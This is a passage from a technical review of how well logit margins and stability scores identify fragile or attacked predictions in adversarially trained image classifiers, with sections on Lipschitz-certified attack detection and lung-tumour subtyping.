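The cause of the two exceptions is unknown. Unequal distances between class vectors explain little, because replacing the logit margin with the exact feature margin only raised τ from 0.28 to 0.32 in one network and from 0.43 to 0.45 in the other. Both networks were trained with methods that push the decision boundary away from individual training images, but this can't be the whole explanation, because a network trained with MMA against ℓ2 attacks had a τ of 0.66.

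The features of both networks contain information that the logit margin does not capture. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small five-layer network to predict the input margin from the features, using 5,000 training images whose input margins they had estimated by attack. This learned score raised τ to 0.57 and AUROC to 88.5% for the MMA network, and to 0.62 and 93.7% for DyART. Catching 95% of the fragile images still meant wrongly flagging 51% of the robust ones for MMA and 33% for DyART.

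### Limits of the ranking

These results apply to networks trained for robustness. In a standard network, nearly every image is fragile at the usual perturbation budgets, so there are almost no robust images to separate from fragile ones with a margin cutoff. The logit margin might still correctly rank images by their tiny distances to the decision boundary.

The estimated input margins may also be too large, because an attack can miss a closer boundary point. If FAB works poorly on some images, τ partly measures agreement with FAB's estimates rather than with the true distances. The comparison with AutoAttack suggests that the errors are small around 8/255, but it does not test the estimates at other distances.

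Under full neural collapse, the logit margin could stop indicating how robust an individual image is. Every image of a class would have the same features and therefore the same logit margin, even though the images could still lie at different distances from the decision boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that real collapse is incomplete, and that an image's deviation from its class mean reveals its distance from the boundary. They have not measured how margin consistency changes as a network approaches collapse.

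A robust prediction can be wrong, so a fragility score cannot replace a check for errors. The input margin also measures only the distance to the nearest boundary point. Two images can have the same input margin even if the model classifies a much larger fraction of nearby inputs differently for one than for the other.

### Margins of attacked images

Minimal adversarial examples lie just across the decision boundary, so their logit margins should be small. Ngnawé and colleagues confirmed this for the examples that FAB found. In each margin-consistent network they report, 99% of these examples had margins below a value between 0.01 and 1.64, depending on the network. The cutoffs for catching 95% of fragile images ranged from 1.2 to 11.0, and each network's cutoff was higher than its adversarial margins. A system that uses these cutoffs to flag fragile images would therefore also flag nearly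 all of these adversarial examples.

An attacked image has a small margin only if the attack stops near the decision boundary. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, ran ten steps of ordinary PGD on 14 undefended CIFAR-10 networks and compared random pairs of clean and attacked images. The attacked image had the higher top softmax probability in 63% of pairs at a budget of 2/255, and in about 98% at 8/255. A high margin therefore does not show that an image is unaltered. An attacker who knows which check a system uses can also adapt an input to pass it.

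### When stability adds information

Another way to judge a prediction is to change the image slightly and see whether the prediction stays the same. Kalita and Singh tested whether this gives any information about correctness that softmax confidence doesn't. They applied six mild changes to each image: a 2-degree rotation, a 10% increase in brightness, a 10% increase in contrast, weak noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. Their stability score is higher when more of these changes leave the predicted class the same and when the top probability moves less. They tested convolutional networks and vision transformers on three sets of photographs and one of retinal scans.

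The table gives AUROC for two tasks, finding misclassified images and telling clean images from attacked ones.

| Task | Top softmax probability | Stability score |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, convolutional networks with frozen features | 87.6% | 81.9% |
| Errors, vision transformers | 89.1% | 85.5% |
| Errors, networks trained on CIFAR-10 | 92.0% | 90.4% |
| PGD attacks, budget 2/255 | 37.0% | 82.9% |
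| PGD attacks, budget 8/255 | 2.3% | 72.6% |

On clean images the stability score was worse than softmax confidence, and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Kalita and Singh explain this with an inequality. If a change to the image moves the logits by the vector Δ, the prediction can change only if

m ≤ √2·‖Δ‖₂

where m is the label-free logit margin. The proof is the same as for the Lipschitz guarantee, with the measured change in the logits in place of a bound. Stability can therefore add information only if correct and incorrect predictions with the same clean logits respond differently to the changes. When Kalita and Singh compared images with similar margins, the size of the logit change separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of only 51.5%. The stability score was mostly a noisier version of the margin.

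Noise and attacks can make the network confident in a wrong class. Blurring an image removes some of the noise, so a prediction that depended on the noise tends to change. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, the stability score beat the logit margin by 5 to 11 points of AUROC. But when Kalita and Singh added the stability measures to a detector trained only on clean images, its AUROC on noisy images rose by less than one point.

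*Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) also reports that attacked images are unstable. Sliding a 7 × 7 mask across a clean image had little effect on its label or confidence, but adversarial examples were highly sensitive to it. The result depends on the type of change, however. When Kalita and Singh used only weak noise, AUROC fell to 6.1% at a budget of 8/255, so attacked images were nearly always more stable than clean ones. This resembles the false stability that Xing and colleagues found in CLIP.

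#### A guarantee for mild changes

The inequality also gives a certificate that needs only the logit margin of a new image. For an error level of 5%, it works as follows.

1. Apply the six changes to 1,000 calibration images, which need no labels.
2. For each image, multiply the largest logit change by √2.
3. Sort the results and use the 951st smallest as the cutoff.
4. Certify a new image if its logit margin exceeds the cutoff.

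The chance that a new image is certified but switches class under one of the six changes is at most 5%, assuming that the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable (roughly, that they come from the same source). Across 84 runs, the method certified an average of 23.2% of images, and at most 0.3% of images in any run were both certified and unstable. Certified predictions were correct 98.9% of the time, compared with 82.6% for other predictions.

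The formal guarantee is weaker than these measurements. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the method certified only 1.2% of images, so the 5% limit would have held even if every certified prediction had changed. The certificate covers only the six chosen changes, so it does not guarantee robustness to the worst perturbation within a budget.

### Certified detection of attacks

To cover worst-case perturbations, one again needs a Lipschitz constant. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, use one to guarantee that a detector rejects every successful attack within an ℓ2 budget. Let q(x) be the logit margin of a correctly classified image, and let q(x̂) be the margin by which the wrong class leads after the attack. The original class's lead over the new one must have fallen by at least q(x)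 + q(x̂). In a network with Lipschitz constant L it can fall by at most √2·L‖δ‖₂, so

q(x̂) ≤ √2·L‖δ‖₂ − q(x)

The defender doesn't know q(x) but knows it isn't negative, so rejecting every input with a margin of at most √2·Lε is enough. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the cutoff is 0.71. An attacker can't produce a larger margin within the budget, however many steps the attack takes.

The detector also rejects many clean images. On a CIFAR-10 network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, it rejected 31.5% of them at a budget of 0.3 and 58.5% at 0.5. A detector based on the network's own certified radii rejected 59.0% and 86.0%. Zhang and colleagues present the lower rejection rates as an advantage of their method, but with the same constants the two rules are identical, because a margin below √2·Lε is equivalent to a guaranteed radius below ε. The difference probably comes from how the two detectors calculate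 the radius.

No useful global constant is available for ordinary networks, so Zhang and colleagues estimate a local one by running a short attack on the incoming image and measuring how quickly its margin falls. One version also searches for a nearby image with a larger margin and includes it in the estimate. The table shows results for that version with a VGG16 on CIFAR-10.

| Training and ℓ2 budget | Successful attacks rejected | Clean images rejected |
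|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.1 | 100% | 29.9% |
| Ordinary, 0.5 | 100% | 93.6% |
| Adversarial, 0.5 | 99.6% | 32.2% |

At the usual budget of 0.5, the detector is almost useless on the ordinary network because it rejects nearly everything, as expected if nearly every image is fragile. Adversarial training makes the detector much more practical.

With the local estimate, the guarantee covers only some attacks. In the first row, 75.0% of successful attacks were both rejected and certified. The certificate requires the local estimate to be at least as large as a value that depends on the unaltered image. Zhang and colleagues could check this because they had the unaltered images, but a defender who sees only the attacked image cannot tell which rejections are certified.

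### Margin consistency in lung-tumour images

In *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to microscope slides of lung tumours. They trained networks to distinguish five growth patterns of the cancer, using 143 slides divided into 203,226 small patches. Each network computes features for the patches, averages them with learned weights and calculates logits for the whole slide. During training, they gave more weight to slides with small logit margins, assuming that the predictions for these slides were fragile. They also added one loss to group slides of the same class and another to preserve differences between tissue patterns when the features were perturbed.

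The best network reached 95.9% accuracy, compared with 91.7% when trained with cross-entropy alone. These figures may be optimistic, because Sabouri Rad and colleagues describe only training and validation sets and used validation accuracy to decide when to stop training. The three networks reached between 73.1% and 80.1% accuracy on slides from another dataset without further training.

Sabouri Rad and colleagues report Kendall correlations of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation as evidence of margin consistency. These correlations are between logit margins and feature margins, which are closely related by definition because the last layer is linear. They did not measure input margins, so their results do not show whether a small logit margin identifies slides whose classification could change after a small change to the image. Running a minimal-perturbation attack on the slides and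 comparing the resulting distances with the logit margins would test this directly.
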